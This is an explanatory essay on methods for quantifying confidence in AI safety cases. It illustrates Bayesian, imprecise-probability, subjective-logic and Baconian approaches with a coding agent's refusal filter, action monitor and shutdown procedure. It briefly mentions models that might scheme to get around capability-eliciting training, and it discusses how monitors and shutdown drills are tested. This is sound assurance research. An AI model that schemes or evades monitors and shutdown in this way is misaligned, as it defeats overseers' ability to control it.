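A uniform prior is a strong assumption with no evidence behind it, and a developer's own prior may be optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids relying on either. The assessor states only the beliefs they are willing to defend, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst answer.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure from some unsafe state is below 0.001. This is only a partial belief. Infinitely many priors fit it, because it doesn't specify how the 90% is spread below 0.001 or how the remaining 10% is spread above it.

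A common version of the method starts from the assessor's confidence that the system has no relevant fault. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, gives the formula for the chance of surviving n demands, meaning n occasions on which the system has to work:

P(survives n demands) = P(no fault) + P(fault) × (1 − q)ⁿ

Here q is the chance of failure on each demand if there is a fault. The first term does not shrink as n grows, which is how people can gain confidence in an aircraft without 115,000 years of tests. Nobody knows q, but Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo proved that the worst-case prior for q puts all its probability on a single value.

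Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the refusal filter has no fault for single English requests, and wants to know the chance that it stops the next sixty. A large fault would almost certainly have appeared in the first sixty tests, and a tiny one would rarely matter. The worst case is a failure rate of about 1.2%, because such a fault would go undetected in sixty tests nearly half the time and could easily show up in the next sixty. Even then, the chance that the filter stops all sixty is 0.974, compared with 0.504 under the uniform prior.

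Most of that improvement comes from the stated 90%. For D, which has no tests, the same stated confidence gives a worst-case probability of 0.9 that the shutdown procedure works next time, so the method only returns what the assessor put in. If the assessor states nothing, the worst case is zero for both D and A. For A, this is because the permitted priors then include one in which the filter almost always fails. Sixty successes would be extremely unlikely under that prior, but it gives no weight to any better explanation of them. A, B and D are then all zero, so the method can no longer distinguish an untested safeguard from a missing one.

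Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much extra testing this caution requires. They asked how many failure-free demands it takes to be 99% sure that software will handle the next 46 without failure. With a full uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only the probability that this prior puts in each of three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst within each range. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the boundaries. The exact shape of the uniform prior had therefore replaced roughly nine-tenths of the testing, and few assessors could defend that shape.

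The method is conservative only for the question it was set up to answer. The prior that gives the most pessimistic forecast of future failures may not give the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below some limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, found that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question produces errors "in the direction of unjustified optimism". Salako and Muhammad note that the usual calculation assumes that demands are independent, and that small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

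The assessor still has to supply a justified belief, a suitable model of the trials and a precise question. For AI, the belief is the hardest of these. Rushby's analysis needs confidence above 0.9 that the system is free of faults, and in aviation that confidence comes from knowing how engineers designed and checked the software. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can find comparable reasons after the fact for machine-learning systems, which lack the structure and design that could provide them. In the coding agent, the shutdown procedure may be ordinary software that engineers can inspect line by line, so confidence of 0.9 is easier to defend for D than for the learned filter, even though only the filter has passed any tests. Other methods report a range from the worst case to the best.

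### Asking a panel of language models

Test counts and code inspection cannot settle claims that depend on what people will do. In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues give the example of a claim that a developer will take its AI system offline within a day of learning that its safety case has failed. The assessor has to forecast whether executives would follow the emergency procedure when it costs them money.

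The forecasts came from an adaptation of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts here were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, playing 40 roles such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability, and the process ended when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards copies whose answers had varied less between rounds.

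They tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions dated from after 1 December 2023 and the model's training data ended that October, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the panel, because the human forecasts were taken just before each question closed and could draw on months of later news. The panel may also have been wrong more often when its members disagreed, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

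Good calibration is weaker support than it may seem. If half of all the questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's probabilities were in fact less extreme than the human forecasters'. Metaculus questions are also about public events that resolve within months, whereas many claims in a safety case may never be shown true or false.

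Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight doubts about Goemans and colleagues' hacking template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and get around the extra training meant to reveal their abilities. Across ten runs, the answers for each doubt had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues present this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose estimates can vary greatly and are hard to reproduce. But fifty copies of one model share the same training and can share the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent people.

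The panel gave a probability of 67%, plus or minus 6 points, to one of the eight doubts, that developers have incentives not to shut their systems down. This could be a reasonable starting point for a company that has never run a shutdown drill, but it is a prior based on what the model learned about companies in general. The 6 points measure only how much the panel's answer changed from run to run. If the coding agent's developer entered the figure beside its shutdown procedure, the claim would have a number and a margin of error even though nobody had run a drill.

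## Do probability ranges and belief functions keep ignorance visible?

A probability of 0.5 can rest on a hundred mixed results or on none. Two related groups of methods distinguish these cases by reporting more than one number. Probability ranges give a lower and an upper probability. Belief functions divide confidence into a share for the claim, a share against it and a share that no evidence has settled.

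### Lower and upper probability

The statistician Peter Walley developed an influential theory of probability ranges. A claim's lower probability is the smallest that the evidence allows, and its upper probability is the largest. Walley explained them as betting prices. For a ticket that pays £1 if the coding agent's shutdown procedure works, the lower probability is the most that a cautious person would pay to buy it, and the upper probability is the least they would accept to sell it. Someone who knows nothing about the procedure would pay nothing and would not sell for less than £1, so their range runs from 0 to 1.

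This range represents ignorance better than 0.5 does, because 0.5 depends on how people list the possible outcomes. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) gives the reasoning. A person with no information has no reason to favour any outcome, so each should get the same probability. If an engineer lists two results of a shutdown drill, "the agent stops in time" and "it does not", each gets one half. If the engineer then splits the second into "it stops late" and "it never stops", the probability of stopping in time drops to one third, although nobody has learned anything. Walley proved that the range from 0 to 1 is the only coherent answer that treats all outcomes alike and stays the same however people divide them.

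Test results then narrow the range. Suppose a prior counts for as much as W imaginary attempts, of which a fraction t succeeded. After r successes in n real attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is:

(r + Wt) / (n + W)

An ordinary Bayesian picks one value of t. Walley fixed W and used every value of t between 0 and 1 at once. With W = 2, this gives the range:

[r / (n + 2), (r + 2) / (n + 2)]

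The lower end of the range counts both imaginary attempts as failures, and the upper end counts both as successes. The rule of succession counts one as a failure and the other as a success, so its answer is always the midpoint of the range.

| Safeguard | Attempts stopped | Range for the next attempt | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refusal filter | 60 of 60 | [0.968, 1] | 0.032 |
| B. Plug-in screening | 0 of 10 | [0, 0.167] | 0.167 |
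| C. Action monitor | 50 of 100 | [0.490, 0.510] | 0.020 |
| D. Shutdown procedure | 0 of 0 | [0, 1] | 1 |

C and D both scored 0.5 under the rule of succession, but they now look very different. A's narrow range covers only the kind of request the testers tried, so the company should give the untested parts of the claim their own range of [0, 1]. For B, the company can enter [0, 0] because it knows the screening does not exist.

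W is partly a matter of judgement. Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009). D's range is [0, 1] whatever the value, but W determines how fast the range narrows. Raising D's lower probability from 0 to 0.5 would take two successful drills with W = 2 and ten with W = 10.

For rare events, W = 2 can be much too low. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, studied systems with several redundant components that sometimes fail together. In their example, an analyst expects 0.5% of failures to involve all four components, and none of 36 recorded failures does. With W = 2, the estimate falls to about 0.03%. Yet if the true figure were 0.5%, there would still be an 83% chance of no such event in 36 failures, so the record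 is hardly evidence against that expectation. Troffaes and colleagues recommend values of W between 1 and 10 for such problems. With W = 10, the refusal filter's lower probability would be 0.857 instead of 0.968.

### Belief and plausibility

In the 1960s and 1970s, Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a different method that produces similar ranges. In Dempster-Shafer theory, an assessor distributes a total mass of 1 and can place it on sets of possibilities as well as on single ones. For a yes-or-no claim, mass can go to "true", "false" or "either".

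*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) illustrates this with an indicator light. An assessor assigns a mass of 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "either". Belief in a claim is the total mass on possibilities that guarantee it, so belief that the light is on is 0.2. Plausibility is the total mass on possibilities compatible with the claim, so the plausibility that the light is on is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. People usually read belief and plausibility as lower and upper probabilities.

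The mass on "either" lets an assessor doubt a report without believing the opposite. Suppose an engineer says the shutdown procedure works, and the assessor gives this report a weight of 0.8. In ordinary probability, a 0.8 chance that the procedure works implies a 0.2 chance that it does not. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the remaining 0.2 can go to "either", because a weakness in the report is not evidence of a fault in the procedure.

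The distinction holds only if the assessor uses all three options. Guiochet and colleagues assume in their model of safety cases that the basic elements of the argument cannot be false, so they fix the mass on "false" at zero. Each element's confidence and uncertainty then add up to 1. The missing plug-in screening and the untested shutdown procedure would both get a confidence of 0 and an uncertainty of 1, so a reader could not tell which to build and which to test. Guiochet and colleagues also expect authors to remove any element with zero confidence from the argument. That is reasonable for evidence that turned out to be worthless, but removing the claim that the shutdown procedure works would also remove the gap from the record.

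### Subjective logic

Audun Jøsang built on Dempster-Shafer theory to create subjective logic, which gives simple rules for turning test results into masses and for reasoning with them. As Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, defines it, an opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, together with a base rate a, the probability the claim would have without any evidence. After r successes and s failures, with n = r + s:

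b = r / (n + 2)

d = s / (n + 2)

u = 2 / (n + 2)

The 2 is the same prior weight as in Walley's formula. The four safeguards get these opinions:

| Safeguard | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refusal filter | 0.968 | 0 | 0.032 |
| B. Plug-in screening | 0 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| C. Action monitor | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 |
| D. Shutdown procedure | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These figures contain the same information as the ranges. Belief is the lower probability, belief plus uncertainty is the upper probability, and uncertainty is the width. For B, that gives a range from 0 to 0.167. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, point out that the three shares are equivalent to an interval, since any two of them determine the third. They question how much subjective logic adds to the older theory. In a safety case, the three shares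 are still useful because they give the known gap its own column. A reader can see that B has a disbelief of 0.833 and D has none without having to interpret the two ranges.

B stands out this clearly only because someone ran ten tests. After one failed test, its opinion would have been (0, 0.333, 0.667), which looks more like an unexamined claim than a known gap. When engineers know from the design that a safeguard is missing, they should set disbelief to 1 directly.

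### Contradictory results that look well established

In these formulas, uncertainty depends only on the number of results. C, the monitor, therefore has the lowest uncertainty of the four safeguards, even though its two test campaigns gave opposite results.

Wang and Singh (2007), in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, criticised Jøsang's approach for this. They considered someone who has dealt with a stranger four times. In the version of the formula they examined, which has a prior weight of 1, certainty (1 minus uncertainty) is 0.80 whether all four dealings went well or two went well and two badly. Wang and Singh proposed measuring certainty by how far the posterior distribution departs from a flat line:

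certainty = ½ ∫ |f(p) − 1| dp

Here f is the posterior density of the success rate p, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. With four results, this certainty is 0.54 if they all agree and 0.29 if they split evenly. But it also rises with the number of results, and with a hundred results a split lowers it fairly little. It is about 0.95 for a hundred successes, about 0.76 for C's pooled record, and 0 for D, so C would still look like a claim that people know a lot about.

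Jøsang later addressed the problem by measuring conflict separately. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) distinguishes vacuity, which is a lack of evidence, from dissonance, which is conflicting evidence. For a yes-or-no claim, its measure of dissonance is twice the smaller of belief and disbelief. The two measures clearly separate safeguard C, with a vacuity of 0.02 and a dissonance of 0.98, from safeguard D, with a vacuity of 1 and a dissonance of 0.

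An engineer still cannot tell from the dissonance that the two campaigns had different results. A monitor that caught 25 of 50 actions in each campaign would have the same totals and the same dissonance, even though its results were consistent. An engineer can see the difference only by analyzing the campaigns separately. The first gives a range of [0.865, 0.904] and the second gives [0.096, 0.135]. These ranges are narrow and far apart, so the engineer can see that something changed between the campaigns.

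Reporting one range wide enough to cover both campaigns, [0.096, 0.904], makes C look much like D, and a manager might respond by ordering more tests when the company needs to find out why the existing ones disagree. Troffaes and colleagues also produce a wider range when results contradict earlier expectations, by letting W vary between two values. Suppose the first campaign leads engineers to expect a catch rate between 85% and 95%, and they let W run from 1 to 10. A second campaign that caught 45 of 50 would give [0.892, 0.908], while the actual 5 of 50 gives [0.115, 0.242]. The extra width is a useful warning, but someone who sees only the final range still cannot tell whether it comes from conflicting results or too few tests.

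### Turning an opinion back into one number

Many decisions end with a comparison against a threshold, and for that people often convert an opinion into a single probability:

probability = b + a·u

The base rate a determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour. The default for a yes-or-no claim is one half, which gives the same result as the rule of succession, a score of 0.5 for both C and D. A base rate of 0.9 works like the optimistic prior and gives D, which nobody has tested, a score of 0.9, while C, which has a hundred results, scores only 0.508.

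Dezert and colleagues show how much the choice of base rate can matter even when there is some evidence. On the same evidence, an opinion with a belief of 0.10, a disbelief of 0.40 and an uncertainty of 0.50 becomes a probability of 0.35 if the base rate is one half and about 0.27 if it is one third.

Jøsang has a good reason for including base rates. When a stranger walks into a clinic, the doctor knows nothing about whether that person has a particular infection, so uncertainty is 1. A base rate of one half would then give the stranger a 50% chance of infection, which is far too high for most diseases. Statistics from the local population give a much better base rate. A base rate for D could be equally sound if it came from records of how often similar shutdown procedures worked in their first drill. Without such records, 0.9 is only the developer's opinion.

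An optimistic base rate can also discourage testing. If the company accepts any safeguard that scores at least 0.85, a base rate of 0.9 lets D pass without a drill. One successful drill would raise D's score to 0.933 but wouldn't change the decision, while one failed drill would lower it to 0.6 and block the release. If the acceptance rule used belief alone, D would start at 0, and only successful drills could raise its score.

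### Objections and replies

Critics of Dempster-Shafer theory have focused on Dempster's rule, the original method for combining evidence from independent sources. An assessor multiplies the masses from the two sources, discards every contradictory combination, and scales up the rest so they add to 1 again. When the sources strongly disagree, the rule can give strange results.

Wang and Singh describe a patient who sees two doctors about a headache. The first gives probabilities of 0.79 for meningitis, 0.2 for a brain tumour and 0.01 for neither. The second gives the same probabilities, but with concussion in place of meningitis. Combining the two opinions reduces each doctor's preferred diagnosis to 0.79 × 0.01, or 0.0079, because it is compatible only with the other doctor's 0.01 for "neither". The tumour gets 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. About 94% of the combined mass is contradictory and is discarded.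 Rescaling the rest gives the tumour a probability of about 0.72, although both doctors thought it unlikely.

The action monitor example shows the same weakness. If an assessor turns each campaign into an opinion and combines them with Dempster's rule, 76% of the mass is contradictory. The remaining mass gives a belief of 0.497, a disbelief of 0.497 and an uncertainty of 0.006. Combining contradictory results this way makes the monitor look even better understood than pooling them did.

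Some defenders reply that people should use a different rule. Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün (2023), in *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence*, note that the problem has prompted many variations, each with advantages and drawbacks. Jøsang keeps Dempster's rule for a narrower purpose, under the name "belief constraint", and combines independent evidence by cumulative fusion, which in effect adds up the counts. The other reply is that the objection concerns how people combine evidence, not how they represent it. D remains (0, 0, 1) under any rule until someone supplies evidence about it. Neither reply solves the problem with C, because adding up the counts also hides the disagreement between its campaigns.

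Another objection is that someone who starts from complete ignorance cannot learn from data. The conservative method had this problem when the assessor stated no beliefs, and Walley proved the general result that anyone who allows every possible prior ends with the range [0, 1], whatever the data.

Walley's solution was near-ignorance, in which the assessor starts with [0, 1] for the next attempt but uses W to limit how much weight each prior carries, so sixty successes could narrow the filter's range. But Piatti and colleagues proved that even near-ignorance prevents learning if an observation can be wrong. In their example, a medical test occasionally gives a false result. Walley's set includes priors that come arbitrarily close to certainty that everyone is healthy, and under these priors every positive result is probably an error. The range therefore stays at [0, 1] no matter how many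 people take the test or how small its error rate is.

This matters for AI because companies often use automatic graders, which make mistakes, to decide whether a filter blocked a request. Strictly, the filter's range should then go back to [0, 1], but only because of extreme priors. If the grader wrongly records a success 1% of the time, only a prior with an average success rate far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ could still give a low estimate after sixty recorded successes. Piatti and colleagues suggest developing models that start with very weak beliefs, but slightly stronger ones than near-ignorance. For example, the company could rule out averages below 0.01 and above 0.99. D's range would become [0.01, 0.99], which still shows that nobody knows, and sixty recorded successes would raise A's lower end to about 0.97 despite the imperfect grader.

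People also complain that ranges are too wide to guide a choice. If a board knows only that the shutdown procedure works with a probability between 0 and 1, it cannot calculate the expected loss from a release and needs another rule for deciding. But the board can see from the width that a drill would be more useful than further discussion, and for ordinary levels of reliability the range narrows quickly. Eighteen successful drills in a row would narrow the range for D to [0.9, 1].

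The complaint is much stronger for claims about very rare failures. Ranges based on test counts will never be narrow enough to support such claims, so the support has to come from knowledge of the design, as it does for airliners.

### Mapping an assurance argument to subjective logic

A safety case contains many connected claims, so an opinion about one safeguard covers only part of it. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns an opinion to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and an operation to every connection between them.

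| Connection in the argument | Operation in subjective logic |
|---|---|
| Evidence or a subclaim supports a claim | Conditional deduction |
| A claim needs all of its subclaims | Multiplication, the counterpart of AND |
| Any one of several subclaims is enough | Co-multiplication, the counterpart of OR |
| Independent lines of support back the same claim | Cumulative fusion |
| A claim depends on an assumption | Conditional deduction, or leave the claim conditional |

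Conditional deduction extends a familiar rule of probability:

P(claim) = P(premise) × P(claim if premise true) + P(premise false) × P(claim if premise false)

In the version for opinions, each of these terms has its own belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The assessor must therefore give two opinions for every supporting link, one about the claim if the premise is true and one about the claim if the premise is false. This makes the quality of the reasoning explicit, because the assessor has to state how strongly the evidence supports the claim, and even good evidence may support it only weakly.

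Herd and colleagues tried the method on a small argument with seven claims and three pieces of evidence. The top claim needs two subclaims. Two redundant lines of support back the first subclaim, but only one of them has any evidence. The second subclaim needs at least one of two safety measures to work, and each measure has its own evidence. For every link, Herd and colleagues assumed an opinion of (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the premise is true and (0, 1, 0) if it is false.

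They then calculated confidence in the top claim under three sets of evidence. With no evidence, the result was (0, 0, 1), so complete ignorance at the bottom of the argument remained complete ignorance at the top. With perfect evidence, it was (0.86, 0, 0.14), and the remaining uncertainty came from the 0.05 attached to each step of reasoning. With mixed evidence, which included some disbelief in both alternative measures, it was (0.74, 0.05, 0.21).

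The line of support without evidence stayed at (0, 0, 1) throughout, yet the subclaim above it reached a belief of 0.91 when the other evidence was perfect. This is correct if the two lines are redundant, because fusing an empty opinion with a strong one leaves the strong one unchanged. But the top-level result would be the same if the author had left out the unexamined line, so a reader has to look at the individual claims to find out what nobody tested. It is harder to work out how an unexamined claim affects the total when that claim is essential. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, describe a replication study in which two NASA researchers got unrealistic results from earlier methods of this kind.

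The assumption that a false premise makes the claim false does not always hold. It is reasonable for the premise "the shutdown drill succeeded", because a failed drill is good evidence against the procedure. But if the premise is "the drill report is reliable", an unreliable report should leave the procedure unexamined. If the assessor enters (0, 1, 0) as the opinion on the claim when this premise is false, the calculation would turn an unexamined procedure into a known gap. The assessor should enter (0, 0, 1) instead.

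Herd and colleagues confuse ignorance with disbelief, although the method they use is designed to separate the two. To see how much the top claim depends on an assumption, they vary their confidence in that assumption. They label one setting "full uncertainty" but give it a belief of 0, a disbelief of 1 and an uncertainty of 0, which the same sentence describes as "total disbelief". Engineers misled by a label like this could repair something that they should be testing.

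They acknowledge two larger limitations. Several of the operations require independent evidence, which is often missing because many measurements use the same dataset or AI model. If two teams each report on the same sixty filter tests and an assessor fuses their reports as independent, the tests count as 120 and the filter's uncertainty falls from 0.032 to 0.016. Subjective logic has an operation for dependent evidence, averaging fusion, but the assessor has to notice the dependence first.

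The other limitation is the number of judgements. Even this small argument has six supporting links and needs twelve conditional opinions. Herd and colleagues used the same assumed pair for every link. A real safety case could need hundreds of opinions, and experts would have to give most of them without test results to count. An expert who has never seen the shutdown procedure run could enter (0.9, 0, 0.1) for it as easily as (0, 0, 1), and the calculation would work with either.

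## What do evidential weight and Baconian grades add to probability?

A probability calculation can include an expert's confident opinion about a shutdown procedure that nobody has run. Two ideas from philosophy focus on the evidence itself. Evidential weight is the amount of relevant evidence, whether it supports the claim or counts against it. A Baconian grade shows how many kinds of challenge a claim has survived.

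### Keynes on evidential weight

After the first test campaign, the coding agent's action monitor had an estimated 0.885 probability of catching the next harmful action. Pooling those results with the second campaign's lowered the estimate to 0.5, but the company now had twice as much evidence behind it.

The economist John Maynard Keynes described this effect in 1921, in a chapter reprinted in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*. He wrote that new evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, "but it will always increase its 'weight'". Weight is lowest when there is no evidence, as with the untested shutdown procedure. The monitor and the shutdown procedure both have a probability of 0.5, but the monitor's has far more weight.

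Weight doesn't indicate whether the evidence supports a claim or counts against it. Keynes held that a claim and its negation always have equal weight, because evidence that brings one closer to proof brings the other equally close to disproof. If the plug-in screening fails ten times, those failures add weight to the claim that it works, even though they count against that claim. A reader therefore also needs the probability.

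Keynes also thought that people could compare weights only in some cases. The clearest is when one body of evidence includes all of another and more, as the monitor's two campaigns together include the first. It isn't obvious whether the filter's sixty tests outweigh the monitor's hundred, because they bear on different claims. He also rejected the likely error of an estimate as a measure of weight. More evidence usually shrinks that error, but the monitor's second campaign increased it. The catch rate was probably close to 0.9 after the first campaign, but after the second it could be close to 0.9 or 0.1, depending on conditions that nobody has identified.

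*Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports that some philosophers have questioned Keynes's account, and credits Jochen Runde with noticing that Keynes assumes relevant evidence always adds weight. Suppose the company discovers that its testers ran all sixty filter tests on an older version. This is relevant evidence, so by Keynes's definition the weight goes up, yet the company has less to go on than it thought. A defender of Keynes could reply that the company had overestimated the weight before.

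I. J. Good used nearly the same term, "weight of evidence", for a different quantity, the confirmation measure described earlier. In *Weight of Evidence*, he compared this measure to the scales of justice, with favourable evidence on one side and unfavourable on the other. He complained that Keynes put all the evidence on the same side, and likened this to weighing the documents that the evidence is printed on.

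Good suggested that Keynes's idea could be given a number by adding up the sizes of the weights of evidence and ignoring their signs. The monitor's two campaigns, at about +38 and −38, cancel out in Good's own total but would add up to about 76 this way, while the shutdown procedure would still have zero. This distinguishes the monitor from the shutdown procedure, but the figure depends on how people divide up the evidence. For example, scoring each of the hundred attempts separately would give about 95.

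### Cohen's method of relevant variables

A large amount of evidence can still be narrow. The filter's sixty tests were all single requests in English, and sixty more of the same would add weight without showing how the filter handles anything else. Francis Bacon made a similar complaint in 1620 about scientists who simply listed favourable instances. He wanted them to find out in how many different circumstances a rule held. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, explains how the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this idea into a formal method:

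1. List the relevant variables for claims of this kind. A variable is a type of circumstance, and it belongs on the list if it has falsified at least one similar claim. For claims about the plumage of birds, one such variable is whether the bird is mating.
2. Put the variables in order, starting with the one that experience suggests is most likely to falsify a claim.
3. Design a series of cumulative tests. The first varies the most important variable, the second varies the first two, and so on.
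4. Grade the claim by the last test it passes. If it passes test i in a series of n, its grade is i|n.

Because the tests are cumulative, a claim that passes the third must also have passed the first and second. The grades therefore rank similar claims, with 3|n above 2|n. Cumulative tests can also find faults that appear only in combination. A filter might stop harmful requests in Welsh and harmful requests spread over a long English conversation, but miss a harmful request spread over a long Welsh conversation.

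Cohen called the grade a "Baconian probability", but it does not behave like an ordinary probability. A grade of 2|4 does not mean a 50% chance and is not equivalent to 1|2.

He illustrated the method with Karl von Frisch's work on honeybees. To find out whether bees can tell colours apart, von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether they came back to it. Returning bees might have been following something other than the colour, so he varied the shape, smell and other features of the food source to see whether any of these explained their return. He also showed that bees could pick out a blue card from a series of grey ones. A colour-blind bee would have confused the blue card with a grey one of the same brightness. Scientific American's *Inside the Wonderful World of Bee Cognition* credits him with first showing that honeybees have colour vision.

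Suppose von Frisch had instead watched a thousand bees return to the same dish with the same smell. Bees that navigated entirely by smell would also have returned every time. Repeating a test can lower a claim's grade by showing that an earlier pass was a mistake, but it cannot raise the grade, because it does not test the claim in a new kind of circumstance.

If the refusal filter stopped 600 single English requests out of 600, its probability of stopping the next one would rise from 0.984 to 0.998 and the upper limit on its failure rate would fall from 5% to 0.5%, but its Baconian grade would not change. Cohen thought both kinds of progress were useful. A larger sample gives a more precise failure rate for the requests the testers tried, while a higher grade gives a reason to think that the rate also holds for other requests.

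### Grading the four safeguards

Suppose the company lists four circumstances in which its safeguards have to work: single English requests, other languages, long conversations and use with tools. In Cohen's system, as Levi describes it in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen* (2008), the least demanding test covers only normal circumstances, and passing it earns a grade of 1|n. Single English requests can serve as the normal circumstances here.

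The filter has passed only that test, so its grade is 1|4 despite its probability of 0.984. The shutdown procedure has passed none, so its grade is 0|4. The plug-in screening, which does not exist, also gets 0|4, so the company cannot tell from the grade alone which of these two to test and which to build.

The same ambiguity affects every grade below the maximum, because a claim that fails a test keeps the grade it earned from easier ones. The filter has a grade of 1|4 now, when nobody has tried a harmful request in French, and it would have the same grade if it had let every such request through.

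Cohen's system offers a partial remedy. Ordinary probabilities for a claim and its negation must add up to 1, but Baconian grades do not work this way. As Levi explains, both can be zero when there is no basis for deciding between them, though if one is positive the other must be zero. The company can therefore grade two opposite predictions about the next harmful attempt:

| Safeguard | Probability of stopping it | Grade for "the safeguard will stop it" | Grade for "it will get through" |
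|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refusal filter | 0.984 | 1 out of 4 | 0 out of 4 |
| B. Plug-in screening | 0.083 | 0 out of 4 | 4 out of 4 |
| C. Action monitor, if both campaigns covered the same circumstances | 0.5 | 0 out of 4 | 0 out of 4 |
| D. Shutdown procedure | 0.5 | 0 out of 4 | 0 out of 4 |

The second grade separates B from D. With no screening, an attempt will get through in any circumstances, so the prediction that it gets through receives the highest grade. But C now looks like D, because the second campaign refutes the rule that the monitor catches harmful actions and the first refutes the rule that it misses them, which leaves both predictions without support.

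That result depends on the condition in the table. If the first campaign used single English requests and the second used long conversations, and the company counts a 90% catch rate as a pass, the monitor's grade is 1|4. The engineers can't grade the monitor until they find out what differed between the campaigns. Cohen thought that scientists often respond to a failure this way, by keeping the law and looking for the range of cases in which it holds.

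When a conclusion needs several claims to be true, Cohen gave the conclusion the lowest grade among those claims. So if a system's safety depends on both blocking requests and shutting down, a long record of blocked requests cannot make up for a missing shutdown drill.

Cohen also argued that a high probability is the wrong reason to accept a claim, and the lottery paradox supports him. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. A person who accepts any claim that probable will accept that each ticket will lose, although one must win. Cohen gave both "this ticket will win" and "this ticket will lose" a grade of zero, so that people would suspend judgement about both. Someone deciding whether to buy a ticket should still use 0.999, but that number comes entirely from facts about the lottery, just as a 0.9 prior for the shutdown procedure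 may come entirely from facts about other companies' procedures.

### Counting unanswered questions

David Schum, who studied evidence in law and other fields, extended Cohen's method to chains of reasoning. He drew attention to n minus i, the number of listed questions still unanswered. Anyone who accepts the conclusion anyway assumes that the answers would have been favourable.

Schum's main example was a witness in court. To conclude from the testimony that the event happened, a listener has to infer that the witness believes what they are reporting, that the belief matches what their senses told them, and that their senses were accurate. Each inference has its own list of questions, and the unanswered ones add up across the three inferences.

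Concluding from an engineer's report that the coding agent stopped during a drill takes the same three inferences. Suppose reviewers settle three of four questions about the engineer's honesty, two of three about whether hope affected the engineer's memory, and none of three about the display the engineer was watching. The running total of unanswered questions goes from one to two to five. One of the unanswered questions about the display is whether it would have shown "shutdown requested" even if the agent had kept running.

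Schum's reading fits the shutdown procedure, for which all four listed questions are unanswered. It does not fit the plug-in screening, where n minus i is also 4 but the company knows the answers and they are bad.

### From ranks to counts of doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, brought the Baconian notation into assurance cases and changed its meaning. In their version, n is the number of defeaters (specific reasons for doubt) that people have identified, and i is the number they have eliminated. The defeaters need not be in any order, and the tests need not be cumulative.

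Goodenough and colleagues' main example is a small program made of four blocks of code. They ask whether any block contains an error that makes the block fail every time it runs. A successful test that runs three of the blocks eliminates three of the four doubts, so the grade rises from 0|4 to 3|4. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of such an error, the probability that the program has none rises only from 0.996 to 0.999. They prefer the grade because it explains why the test should make anyone more confident, whereas the probability was already high before the test.

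As in Cohen's system, repeating a test does not raise the grade once the doubt it addresses has been eliminated. If the doubt is that a system might fail within 15,000 tests, then 15,000 successes eliminate it, and another 15,000 do not change the grade. A grade of 0|n means that nobody has eliminated any of the n doubts, not that the claim is false.

Goodenough and colleagues see two options when a doubt turns out to be justified. If a system fails in the cold, its developers can fix it or change the claim to say that it works above freezing. The company therefore has to build the coding agent's missing screening or stop claiming it, so the screening should not stay in the case as 0|4 for long.

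The same program shows how much a count depends on the way people list their doubts. The code has only two routes, and the test followed one. An analyst who lists one doubt per route gets 1|2, while an analyst who lists one per block gets 3|4, although the same block is untested in both cases.

### Graydon's objection

Graydon, a researcher at NASA, argues that this change removed the conditions that made Cohen's grades valid. Cohen's grades are ranks, like places in a race. They show which hypothesis has more support but not how much more, and adding them is meaningless. Cohen could compare ranks because every hypothesis faced the same tests in the same order. When people instead count doubts from an unordered list, a higher number may go with weaker support.

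Baconian grades don't reflect that some doubts matter more than others. Graydon gives two possible doubts about a software test report. The testers may have used the wrong version of the software, or random memory errors in the word processor may have changed the report without anyone noticing. Eliminating either doubt gives a grade of 1|2, but an engineer who has ruled out only the memory errors has hardly any reason to trust the report.

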